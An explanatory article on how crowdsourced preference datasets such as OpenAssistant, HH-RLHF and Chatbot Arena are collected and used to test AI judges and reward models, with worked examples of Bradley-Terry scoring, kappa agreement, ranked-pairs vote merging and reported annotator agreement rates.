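# Crowdsourced Preference Datasets as Ground Truth for Judging Helpfulness: OpenAssistant, Label Noise and Annotator Disagreement

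## What is a crowdsourced preference dataset, and why are AI judges tested on one?

A crowdsourced preference dataset is a collection of prompts (questions or requests to an AI assistant), each with two or more replies and a record of which reply people judged better. Developers use these datasets to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers also use them to test AI judges, which are language models that score or compare other models' replies.

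In one test item, the prompt asks for help understanding how the US presidential election works. In the first reply, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests Google. The second is a fluent account of the Electoral College with two errors, giving the number of electors as 270 instead of 538 and the votes needed to win as 250 instead of 270. The recorded winner is the first reply. When Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran their scoring models on this item in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the models strongly favoured the second reply, so the item counted against them. The label came from researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who were testing for honesty. A crowd with no time to check the numbers could easily have chosen the second reply, and the same models would then have been marked correct.

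A preference label records which of two replies to the same prompt was judged better. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) point out in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that every preference dataset contains at least a prompt, two replies and a preference label. Almost everything else varies. A reference label is a label that a benchmark treats as correct when scoring a judge. Judges are usually scored on pairwise accuracy, the share of reply pairs they order the same way as the reference labels, and random guessing would average 50%.

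*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to use a judge. It can compare two replies and name the better one, grade a single reply, or grade a reply using a reference answer. An ordinary chatbot can do all of this when instructed. A reward model is more specialised, because developers train it on preference labels to give each reply a numerical score. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers adjust a language model so that its replies get higher scores from the reward model. RLHF is now one of several training stages, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, discusses it alongside imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Developers also use reward models to filter training data and to pick the best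 of several drafts.

### From scores to probabilities

People make choices and reward models produce numbers. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects the two:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1. The difference is 1, and 1/(1 + e^−1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people would choose A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%.

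Training starts from the labels and adjusts the scores until the recorded winners have high probabilities. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded winner. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. A careless click on B has the same penalty as a considered choice of B and changes the scores by the same amount.

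Bai and colleagues tested such probabilities by grouping pairs of replies by score difference and counting how often their workers had chosen the higher-scoring reply. For reward models trained only on helpfulness labels, these frequencies closely matched the formula's predictions. However, the probabilities describe those workers' choices and apply to other people only to the extent that they choose similarly.

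Benchmarks usually discard the predicted probability. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, which marks a reward model correct on an item whenever it scores the recorded winner higher, so a prediction of 51% counts as much as one of 99%.

### Why helpfulness has no answer key

MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions written by Zheng and colleagues, contains both kinds of problem. One question asks for f(2) when f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, and a line of code can check the answer, 0. Another asks for an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii. Nobody can list the correct posts, and two good ones may have few words in common. Zheng and colleagues thought it extremely hard to write a rule-based program to grade such replies, and they dismissed the older method of counting the words a reply shares with a model answer.

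Helpfulness also depends on who is asking. In a third MT-Bench question, the user asks for an explanation of how GDP, inflation and unemployment relate, then asks for the same explanation for a five-year-old. A reply that suits one reader would not suit the other. Even a very short question can have several equally good answers. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use the example "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers, so a label that ranks "red" above "green" would record the annotator's taste.

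People can often tell which of two replies they prefer, even when they could not write down the rule behind their choice. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful for such intuitions, which are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize". Zheng and colleagues argued that people's preferences directly measure how useful a chatbot is to them. Because human evaluation is slow and expensive, they proposed using GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as a substitute, and compared its judgments with about 3,000 votes by experts and 3,000 by the public.

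That is still the usual check. *DSArena* (2026), which compares data-science agents by human vote, had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro vote blind on 500 pairs and measured how often each model's vote matched the human one. Researchers test reward models in a similar way. Lambert and colleagues added four older preference test sets to RewardBench, but gave them half the weight of the other sections, partly because they are noisy. All these labels directly measure which reply a person chose, but they don't show whether that reply went on to help anyone.

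### Four ways of collecting labels

The label also depends on the annotator pool, the group from which the annotators come, and on what they were doing when they chose.

OpenAssistant was an open project to build a public dataset for training chatbots. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte et al., 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers contributed. They wrote the prompts and most of the replies, and ranked competing replies by preference. The project then combined several people's rankings into a single ranking, called the consensus label. In the published files, the most preferred reply has rank 0. A ranking of three replies yields three preference labels, one for each pair of replies.

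For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, Bai and colleagues hired workers through the platforms MTurk and Upwork. A worker chatted with a language model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and chose the "more helpful and honest" one. Bai and colleagues told the workers that lying is not helpful but otherwise let them decide what helpfulness meant. The researchers selected workers for the quality of their writing and did not screen them for agreement on labels. At one stage, about twenty people had produced some 80% of the data. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply, and the researchers dropped every comparison with the weakest mark, so the dataset leaves out the pairs that workers found closest.

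**Chatbot Arena** is a free website where anyone can type a prompt and receive replies from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the total above 3 million. The site ranks the chatbots by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, which gives each chatbot one score.

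Chiang and colleagues asked visitors for a choice instead of a grade because so many strangers could hardly share one grading scale. Later evidence from the site supports this decision. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change over that period. Visitors became harder to satisfy, and for the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17.1%. But their comparisons stayed stable in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, with no trend in the stronger model's share of the decisive votes.

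Researchers at Stanford built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset from the votes of Reddit users who were not labelling data. They took questions from 18 sections of the discussion site, such as those on cooking and legal advice, and inferred 385,000 preference labels from the scores of the comments underneath. A comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them, so the researchers inferred a preference only where the later comment had the higher score. The difference can be a single point, such as 3 against 2. Scores are also public, and a high one attracts further upvotes, so the result may differ from what the same readers would have chosen independently. The two comments may not both answer the question. In one example that the researchers print, someone wants to separate ten pounds of raspberries into individual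 seeds, and one comment suggests an enzyme while the other says that raspberry stains on a dress will fade.

People wrote the replies in the Stanford set and nearly all of those in OpenAssistant, while models wrote those in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. An OpenAssistant ranking or a Reddit score in the Stanford set combines several people's opinions. An HH-RLHF or Arena label normally records a single choice by one person, so researchers can't tell whether a second person would have chosen the same reply.

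### Measuring agreement

To find out, researchers give the same pairs to more than one person. Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, each choose between reply A and reply B for 100 prompts:

| | Ben chooses A | Ben chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana chooses A** | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| **Ana chooses B** | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They choose the same winner 35 + 35 = 70 times, so their raw agreement is 70%. Two people tossing coins would reach about 50%. Chance-corrected agreement removes that part. The usual measure for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

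kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Ana and Ben each choose A half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to larger groups.

The correction matters most when one option is popular. Say reply A always comes from the stronger of two chatbots, and Ana and Ben each pick it 80 times out of 100. They might agree on A 65 times and on B 5 times, which is again 70%. Chance agreement is now 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa drops to 0.06. Ana and Ben may not have been careless. Both usually prefer the stronger chatbot, but they pick the weaker one mostly on different comparisons.

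Both measures can also compare a judge with a set of reference labels, where raw agreement on pairs is the same as pairwise accuracy. If 80% of the labels favor the stronger chatbot, a judge that always names that chatbot scores 80%, with a kappa of 0. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) guards against this in another way. It treats Chatbot Arena votes as ground truth and computes two rates: how often a judge matched voters who preferred a reply from the model Alpaca-13B, and how often it matched those who preferred the opponent's. A judge that always named the same model would score 100% on one rate and 0% on the other.

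*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reported raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges. On RewardBench, where each item has two options, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 0.956 and a kappa of 0.898, while the much smaller Qwen 3 8B had 0.829 and 0.616. On MT-Bench the gap was far wider, at 0.849 against 0.511 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Norman and colleagues took it as a sign of how much raw agreement overstates a judge's performance. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because their raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, and the kappa appears to include them.

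Neither measure shows that anyone is right. If Ana and Ben both overlook the wrong numbers in the election reply, they agree perfectly.

### Label error and annotator disagreement

Annotator disagreement means that different annotators chose different winners, whether because one of them made a mistake or because they value different things. A label error is a label that the annotator's own stated criteria, carefully applied, would reverse. Label noise is the broader term for anything that makes a recorded label differ from the quantity a benchmark is meant to measure.

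The election item can produce either kind of conflict. An annotator who wants to reward accuracy but misses the wrong numbers and picks the fluent reply has made a label error. Another annotator may notice the mistakes and still prefer a flawed outline of the Electoral College to a suggestion to use Google. This second annotator has not made an error and would choose the same reply again.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, found a way to separate labelling errors from genuine disagreement. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, they reviewed all the reasons anonymously, including their own. A label counted as an error if the annotators who had chosen it no longer accepted any of the reasons for it. In one pair, the price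 of a newspaper insert was "as low as 5 or 6 cents" in the first sentence and up to $5 in the second. One annotator had answered that the second sentence followed from the first, and another that it contradicted it. Both withdrew their answers on review, which left only "neither".

Overall, the annotators withdrew about 11% of their reasons. The items still had 1.5 different labels on average, each with a reason that its author stood by. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had drawn their items from a collection known for conflicting labels, so these rates would not carry over to ordinary data, let alone to judgments of helpfulness. But they show that errors and legitimate disagreement occur in the same items. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) warns that a single correct label may not exist where the disagreement is legitimate.

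The method worked because every label came with a reason that the annotator who wrote it could later reject. A preference label alone gives no reason, so we can't tell whether an annotator missed the wrong numbers or noticed them and preferred the response anyway.

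## How did OpenAssistant collect, filter and rank its replies?

OpenAssistant stored its conversations as trees. The initial prompt is the root, competing replies branch off from it, and each reply can lead to a follow-up message and more replies. Any path down from the root reads as an ordinary conversation. One tree, displayed on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, begins with a question about "monopsony", a market with only one buyer. A volunteer wrote the top-ranked reply, which describes a monopsony employer's power over wages. Three volunteers reviewed it, three people gave it a thumbs-up, and one person skipped labelling it.

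Kilcher and colleagues split the work of creating conversations into small tasks, such as writing a prompt, replying as the assistant, reviewing a message or ranking replies. A volunteer who completed only one task still contributed something usable. Volunteers chose a task themselves or let the website pick one at random, weighted toward what the project needed most. They completed more than 625,000 tasks.

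### From prompt to finished tree

So many people wanted to write prompts that the project held a lottery to decide which prompts would grow into conversations. A prompt also had to pass a review by three volunteers, who looked for spam and unsuitable content. If it was rejected, its conversation tree ended. Kilcher and colleagues give an acceptance threshold of 0.6 but do not define the score. If it was the share of reviewers who approved, two approvals out of three were enough.

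Volunteers then replied in the role of the assistant. They had to use information supported by credible sources, point out anything unverified, keep the reply concise and ask for clarification if the request was unclear. The paper's settings allowed at most two competing replies to a message and one user follow-up to each reply, with a target of nine messages per tree. One prompt, two replies, a follow-up to each reply and two replies to each follow-up make nine messages (1 + 2 + 2 + 4). A tree of that shape has three pairs of competing replies, so it yields three preference labels.

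Kilcher and colleagues changed these settings during collection and list only the values in use when they wrote the paper, so older trees can look different. The guidelines and the website also changed.

Three volunteers reviewed each reply, again with a threshold of 0.6. They marked whether it was spam and whether it broke a rule, for example by containing hate speech or someone's personal information. They also rated it on five-point scales for qualities such as creativity, humour and politeness. When rating overall quality, they had to put accuracy and helpfulness first and research the facts. The task's instructions, *Classifying an assistant reply*, hosted by the nonprofit LAION with the project's other documentation, told reviewers to skip a reply if they could not determine whether it was accurate. This was sensible, but it left the hardest replies to people who thought they could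 judge them, some of whom were probably overconfident.

Moderation was partly automatic. The software deleted a reply once it had more than four red flags, and it halted a tree if more than 25 people declined to reply to the same message. Human moderators examined messages that reviewers had marked as hateful, sexual or otherwise inappropriate. They could delete a single message or everything a user had written. Deleting a message also removed all the messages below it in the tree. Moderators used a "Trollboard" to find troublemakers, which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and downvotes their messages had received.

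Kilcher and colleagues tested the moderation with Detoxify, a program that estimates how toxic a text is. They compared 3,422 deleted messages with 71,359 that had stayed. The deleted messages had higher average scores for obscenity (1.97% against 0.57%) and sexually explicit content (1.39% against 0.18%), so moderators evidently removed some of the worst material. But the scores were low in both groups, and Kilcher and colleagues suggest factual errors and bad grammar as other reasons for deletion. The paper has no comparable test of accuracy, so we don't know how many false replies got through.

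Volunteers ranked each set of replies once it had passed review, and a tree was ready for export when it had all its messages and rankings. By April 12, 2023, volunteers had produced 161,443 messages in 66,497 trees, but only 10,968 trees were complete. Another 52,159 consisted of a single prompt that was still in the lottery. The messages were in 35 languages, and 71% were in English or Spanish.

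### What rankers were supposed to reward

Rankers saw the conversation so far and at least two replies to its last message, and dragged the replies into order. According to LAION's instructions for the task, *Ranking assistant replies*, the most important things were for a reply to fulfil the request and contain no factual inaccuracies, unless the user had asked for them. Rankers also had to compare all the replies with each other, not just pick out the best and worst.

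The full guidelines, which Kilcher and colleagues reprint, add several rules:

- Penalise a reply that lacks adequate warnings or caveats.
- Penalise a reply that is hard to read because of its formatting, capitalisation or other errors.
- Penalise a reply that buries the requested information under superfluous details.
- Put a reply that admits to not knowing the answer below a correct reply but above an incorrect one.
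- Ignore personal beliefs, and ignore how long or short the reply is.

Under the rule about admitting ignorance, the reply that admits not knowing ranks first in the previous section's election example, provided that the ranker spots the errors in the other reply.

Other conflicts have no such rule. Suppose someone asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit. One reply is correct but has no caveats, while the other is vaguer and recommends a lawyer. The guidelines favour accuracy and penalise missing warnings, but they do not specify by how much. Two careful rankers could therefore choose different replies without either making a label error.

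Rankers had to ignore a reply's length unless the reply was padded, and writers had to be concise. Yet the page where volunteers wrote replies had a progress bar to encourage longer messages. Kilcher and colleagues do not report whether longer replies tended to rank higher.

Rankers could also mark every reply as factually incorrect, but they would still have had to submit an order, with one of the wrong replies first. Rank 0 therefore means that a reply was ranked best among those available, which is a problem for any benchmark that treats the top-ranked reply as the right answer. The reviewers' labels are a partial safeguard. The copy on Hugging Face includes a label called "fails_task", and the guidelines define a bad reply as one that ignores the request or contains incorrect information. Users of the dataset could look for top-ranked replies with a high value on that label, but would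 find only the errors that reviewers had caught.

### Merging three rankings into one

The project required three rankings for each set of replies. Kilcher and colleagues did not want to rely on one person's opinion because human preferences vary so much, so they treated the three rankings as ballots in a small election. To count them, they used a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987. It works as follows:

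1. Take every pair of replies and count how many rankers preferred each one.
2. Sort the winning majorities from largest to smallest.
3. Accept the majorities one at a time, but skip any that would create a cycle with those already accepted, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.
4. Put the reply that no other reply beats first, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

In the paper's example, two people rank the replies A > B > C and one person ranks them B > A > C. The counts are:

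| Pair | Votes | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 3 to 0 | A over C |
| B and C | 3 to 0 | B over C |
| A and B | 2 to 1 | A over B |

The program accepts the two unanimous results first and then A over B. These results don't conflict, so the merged ranking is A, B, C. A gets rank 0 even though one person in three thought B was better.

Ranked pairs uses more of each ranking than a count of first places does. Suppose the three rankings are A > B > C, B > A > C and C > B > A. Each reply has one first place, so counting those gives a three-way tie. But B beats both A and C by 2 to 1, so ranked pairs puts B first. A reply that beats every other reply in pairwise comparisons always wins under this method.

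Sometimes no reply does. Take these three rankings:

- Ranker 1: A > B > C
- Ranker 2: B > C > A
- Ranker 3: C > A > B

Rankers 1 and 3 prefer A to B. Rankers 1 and 2 prefer B to C. Rankers 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Every ranker has a perfectly consistent order, but the majorities go round in a circle, and all of them are 2 to 1. The program can accept any two of these majorities and must then skip the third, so the result depends on where it starts:

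| Accepted | Skipped | Merged ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C | C over A | A, B, C |
| B over C, C over A | A over B | B, C, A |
| C over A, A over B | B over C | C, A, B |

Any of the three replies can come first. When majorities differ in size, the method drops the smallest one in the cycle, but here they are equal, so the order depends on a tie-breaking rule, which Kilcher and colleagues do not state in their description of the method. If the result is A, B, C, the preference label favors A over C, although two of the three rankers chose C over A. A judge that agreed with those two would be marked wrong.

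Such circles should be uncommon. If three people ranked three replies at random, 12 of the 216 (6 × 6 × 6) equally likely combinations would form a circle, or one in 18. People who read the replies and broadly agree about them would produce fewer.

The published settings allow at most two replies, so the majority preferences cannot form a circle, and the method reduces to a majority vote of three. The reply with two or three votes gets rank 0 and the other gets rank 1. A unanimous choice and a 2-to-1 split produce the same ranking, although switching one majority vote would reverse the split decision. Three people tossing coins would also produce a winner every time, and they would be unanimous in a quarter of cases.

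To train reward models, Kilcher and colleagues split each merged ranking into all possible pairs of replies and applied the Bradley-Terry loss to each pair. They did not weight the pairs by the size of the majority, so narrow wins had as much influence as unanimous ones.

### Replies pasted from ChatGPT

OpenAssistant collected its data in the months after ChatGPT became popular, so contributors could have pasted ChatGPT's answers as their own replies. The project banned this, and Kilcher and colleagues report that it expelled users who were caught and deleted their contributions. It also searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model" and removed messages containing them.

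This search could only catch chatbot-written replies in which the chatbot identified itself, and it might also have caught some replies written by people. Volunteers were playing an AI assistant, and on subjects such as medicine and law they had to warn the user that, as a language model, the assistant could be wrong. A volunteer who followed this rule could easily have typed the phrase used in the search.

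LAION also asked reviewers to penalise machine-written replies. It suggested detectors such as ZeroGPT, but warned that these tools can both miss machine-written text and flag human text. Downvotes from other users helped to remove generic replies that might have come from a chatbot. Kilcher and colleagues concede that these measures together could not remove all ChatGPT text and that further filtering might be necessary, but they do not estimate how much is left. Some comparisons between "human" replies may therefore be between a person's reply and ChatGPT's, and nothing in the files identifies which ones.

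### Points, power users and a survey

The project gave its unpaid volunteers points, levels and places on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Writing a reply earned more points than writing a prompt because it took more effort. Many of the points came later, when others judged the reply. Its writer gained points if they ranked it highly and lost points if they marked it as spam or voted it down.

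Writers thus had a reason to please the people who ranked them. Rankers and reviewers earned points for completed tasks, which encouraged them to spend less time checking accuracy, even though the guidelines put accuracy first. Checking every claim in a reply can take half an hour, so a volunteer who does it will complete fewer tasks than one who only considers whether the reply sounds right. It is unknown how many volunteers cared about their score.

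A small number of very active users contributed a large part of the dataset, and Kilcher and colleagues warn that it probably overrepresents these users' values and interests. Collecting three separate votes on each set of replies does not solve this problem if the same users keep casting them.

The project surveyed its volunteers through its Discord server, a chat forum for contributors, and received 270 answers. Of those who answered, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Their education and knowledge of AI varied widely. Kilcher and colleagues apply the figures for sex and age to the annotators in general, but the respondents were only 2% of the 13,500 volunteers. They acknowledge that the survey favoured people who used Discord and were active when it was announced. Very active users were likely among them, so the survey may describe the person who made a typical ranking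 better than it describes a typical volunteer.

About 96% of respondents were glad to have contributed to the project. When asked about their rating and ranking work, 59% agreed that the messages had been "really high quality", 30% were neutral and 11% disagreed. About 41% found the tasks repetitive. The satisfaction questions did not cover how often people checked facts or struggled to choose between two replies.

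### Why volunteers ranked each other's writing

OpenAssistant originally planned to have a language model generate several replies to each prompt and ask users to rank them, according to an early project description preserved by the software directory Ecosyste.ms. Several independent users would vote on each set, partly to cope with malicious users and partly to "measure the overall agreement". The project would then train a reward model on the rankings. OpenAI had trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, on rankings of a model's own replies.

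OpenAssistant's volunteers mostly ranked replies written by other volunteers. Kilcher and colleagues explain that the project was already collecting these rankings for quality control, spam filtering and sub-sampling (selecting part of the dataset for training). For example, they trained one model only on the top-ranked conversations. Since the rankings were available, they also used them to train reward models.

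Kilcher and colleagues got mixed results when they compared two models with 30 billion parameters, one trained only to imitate good conversations and one also trained with RLHF. The RLHF model scored higher on the Vicuna Elo rating (1068 against 979), which uses language models as judges. It scored about the same on a set of standard language tests (68.5 against 68.0) and lower on HumanEval, a programming test (0.15 against 0.20). OpenAI had reported more uniform gains from RLHF. Kilcher and colleagues suspected that ranking human-written replies might explain part of the difference, and they planned to test this by collecting rankings of their own models' replies.

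The same mismatch affects tests of judges. A judge usually compares replies from language models, which tend to be fluent and well formatted even when they are wrong. Two volunteers' replies can differ in spelling, effort and basic knowledge of the subject. A judge could spot those differences well and still be poor at choosing between two polished answers.

Models wrote some of the ranked replies. The full dataset includes 8,576 synthetic messages, about 5% of the total. One of them is the sample message on the dataset card, the description that OpenAssistant published with the first release. It is the start of a story by an early OpenAssistant model, and it has rank 0.

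### What the released files contain

The same sample message shows how much information the files leave out. Its quality rating is 0.416, the average of three people's ratings. If the five points on the scale correspond to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the three ratings could have been 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5, which is close agreement. They could also have been 0, 0.25 and 1, in which case one person gave the reply the lowest possible rating and another gave it the highest. The card lists only an average and a count for each label, so we can't tell whether the raters agreed.

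The rankings are condensed further, into a single merged rank for each reply. OpenAssistant lists no fields for the individual rankings, the size of the majority, or the number or identities of the people who ranked the reply. Because the settings changed during collection, users can't be sure that a particular rank is based on exactly three votes. They also can't tell whether the top reply won unanimously, won 2 to 1 or was picked when the majority preferences formed a circle.

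The project had considered keeping the collected rankings, which LAION's design document, *Data Schemas*, lists among the information that could be attached to each message. If it had published them, anyone could have calculated raw agreement and Fleiss' kappa for thousands of prompts. Without them, researchers who want to measure how much people agree about OpenAssistant's replies have to collect new judgments, as a later eye-tracking study did.

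A second release, OASST2, followed with data up to November 5, 2023. The card for it, OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, counts 208,584 messages in 70,642 trees and breaks the trees down by how far they got:

| Stage | Trees |
|---|---:|
| Ready for export | 13,854 |
| Waiting in the prompt lottery | 44,550 |
| Initial prompt under review | 4,319 |
| Still growing | 3,102 |
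| Halted by a moderator | 3,089 |
| Abandoned because of low quality | 1,708 |
| Waiting for rankings | 20 |

The first release's export file had 10,364 trees, slightly fewer than the 10,968 that Kilcher and colleagues counted as complete. The second release's export file had 3,490 more trees than the first, and 135,174 messages, up from 88,838. Across the whole dataset, Chinese messages rose from 4,962 to 11,205 and Russian messages from 9,089 to 15,990. English and Spanish remained the largest languages.

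Anyone using the new export file should check the field that marks deleted messages. OpenAssistant describes the file as free of spam and deleted messages, but the statistics on the same page list 4,376 deleted messages in it. The file has the same fields as the first release, so it still lacks the individual rankings. LAION calls OASST2 the final published dataset.

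## How often do people agree on which reply is more helpful?

The most direct test of OpenAssistant's labels is *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), an eye-tracking study in which new people judged the same replies. Their choices matched OpenAssistant's stored label in 58% of trials. Chance alone would give about 50%, so chance-corrected agreement is only 0.16.

Researchers at Telefónica's research laboratory in Barcelona selected 360 English prompts. For each, they took the two replies furthest apart in OpenAssistant's merged ranking, which should have made the better reply easier to spot. This only helps when a prompt has three or more replies, because with two there is no other pair to choose. Some of the higher-ranked replies may also have won by a narrow majority, and the files don't show which.

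The researchers divided the prompts into eight sets of 45 and gave each set to three of their 24 participants. Each participant had to judge replies to 30 of the 45 prompts and could skip the other 15, for example if the subject was unfamiliar. Participants first read guidelines adapted from OpenAssistant's. For each prompt, they then read two replies, one after the other, and chose between them.

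Results for the eight groups ranged from 42% to 70%. If every choice counts once, each group made 90 choices, and luck alone would typically shift a group's result by about 5 points. The groups' results typically differed from the average by almost twice that. Each group had different people and different prompts, and either could explain the extra variation. Treating the eight groups as eight separate measurements gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 66%, so the participants probably did better than chance, but perhaps not by much.

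Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also give a figure of 59% for 107 prompts that they call "unanimous annotated". This sounds like the prompts on which all three participants preferred the same reply, and 59% would then be alarmingly low. The term appears to mean only that all three participants read the replies, for three reasons:

- Captions elsewhere in the paper describe the subset as trials "read by three participants".
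- If three people each pick 30 of 45 prompts at random, all three will pick the same prompt about 30% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3), which comes to 107 of the 360.
- One group has a result of 44% on ten prompts. If its members had been unanimous on all ten, the result would have to be a multiple of 10%.

So we can't infer anything about clear-cut cases from the 59%. The researchers define their measure as a proportion of trials, but don't explain whether a prompt that several people judged counts once or once per person.

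The sample was small, and every participant had at least a master's degree, whereas the education of OpenAssistant's volunteers varied widely. The replies had to fit on a screen and averaged 58 words. One gives a consumption figure of 9.23 kg per person and cites "Wikipeda", but the procedure had no step for looking things up, although OpenAssistant's rules put accuracy first. The 58% is therefore a weak estimate of how often educated readers would endorse OpenAssistant's labels. It can't be turned into an error rate, because when a participant disagrees with a stored label, either one could be wrong, or neither.

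### Agreement in other collections

Most other collections report higher rates. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected rankings for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, screened them, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. The contractors ranked four to nine model-written replies to each prompt and agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

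A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. They came from the same vendors but had not taken the screening test, so screening evidently isn't necessary for high agreement. The test was also meant to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at recognising harmful replies.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) studied a narrower task, in which labelers compared two summaries of the same text. Labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. On pairs of summaries from one model, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points), so there was no clear difference in consistency between the two groups.

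Stiennon and colleagues also found that, on pairs with enough shared judgments, taking the most common choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. OpenAssistant's labels also come from merged rankings, which makes the 58% in Barcelona look even lower.

For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time on average, which they called poor compared with InstructGPT and the summarisation project. This figure doesn't measure how often the crowdworkers agreed with each other. The workforce also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues expected that its quality had improved.

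Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, later recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course to relabel part of HH-RLHF. The sample had 720 pairs of replies, half from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data. Two annotators judged each pair and could choose either reply or "no preference". The two gave the same answer 59% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions so that annotators would interpret it in their own way.

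MT-Bench has the highest agreement rate. On the first part of each question, two labelers agreed 81% of the time when neither called a tie. The 58 labelers were mostly graduate students, and Zheng and colleagues paid them $20 for judging 20 questions.

| Collection | Whose choices | Task | Treatment of ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| OpenAssistant, judged again | Participants and the stored label | Choose between two short replies | No tie option described | 58% |
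| InstructGPT | Contractors and other contractors | Rank four to nine replies | Not given with the rate | 73% |
| Summaries | Labelers and other labelers | Choose between two summaries | Left out | 73% |
| HH-RLHF | Researchers and crowdworkers | Choose between two replies | Not given with the rate | 63% |
| HH-RLHF, labelled again | Students and other students | Choose between two replies | Counted as a third answer | 59% |
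| MT-Bench, first part | Labelers and other labelers | Choose between two replies | Left out | 81% |

It would be a mistake to rank these annotator pools by the last column.

### Ties can move the rate by 20 points

The same MT-Bench labelers agreed only 63% of the time when Zheng and colleagues counted a tie as a third possible answer. The labelers' choices hadn't changed, but the earlier figure uses only the 479 comparisons in which both people chose a winner, while this one adds 242 in which at least one of them called a tie. Random choice would produce 33% agreement with three answers and 50% with two. Agreement on the second part of the questions was also lower with ties (67%) than without them (82%).

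Dsouza and Kovatchev's results can be broken down further. From the percentages they publish, it follows that out of every 100 pairs:

- both annotators chose the same reply in about 50
- they chose different replies in about 19
- one chose a reply and the other had no preference in about 22
- neither had a preference in about 9.

There are at least three reasonable ways to turn these numbers into an agreement rate:

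| Treatment of "no preference" | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---:|---:|
| It is an answer like any other | 59% | 36% |
| It is compatible with every answer | 81% | 68% |
| Leave out pairs where anyone chose it | 72% | 50% |

Dsouza and Kovatchev report the first two rates, which they call strict and soft agreement. The third rate (50 out of 69) and the chance levels follow from the breakdown. By the third rate, students who had received vague instructions agreed almost as often as InstructGPT's contractors and the summary labelers. Chance alone would have produced a soft rate of 68%, so the observed 81% is weaker evidence of agreement than MT-Bench's similar rate.

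People don't agree much about which pairs are too close to call, either. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, at least one annotator had no preference in about 31 out of 100 pairs, and both had none in only 9 of those. In MT-Bench, at least one labeler called a tie in 242 of the 721 comparisons (about a third), and the published rates imply that both did in only a little over a quarter of those. Leaving out ties therefore removes many pairs on which one person had a preference.

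### Close pairs and broad questions

Agreement also depends on how different the replies are. MT-Bench compared six models, from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so many of its pairs had an obvious winner. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, acting as a judge, agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models were evenly matched and nearly 100% of the time when one was much stronger. Agreement between two people probably follows a similar pattern, in which case the 81% partly reflects the choice of models.

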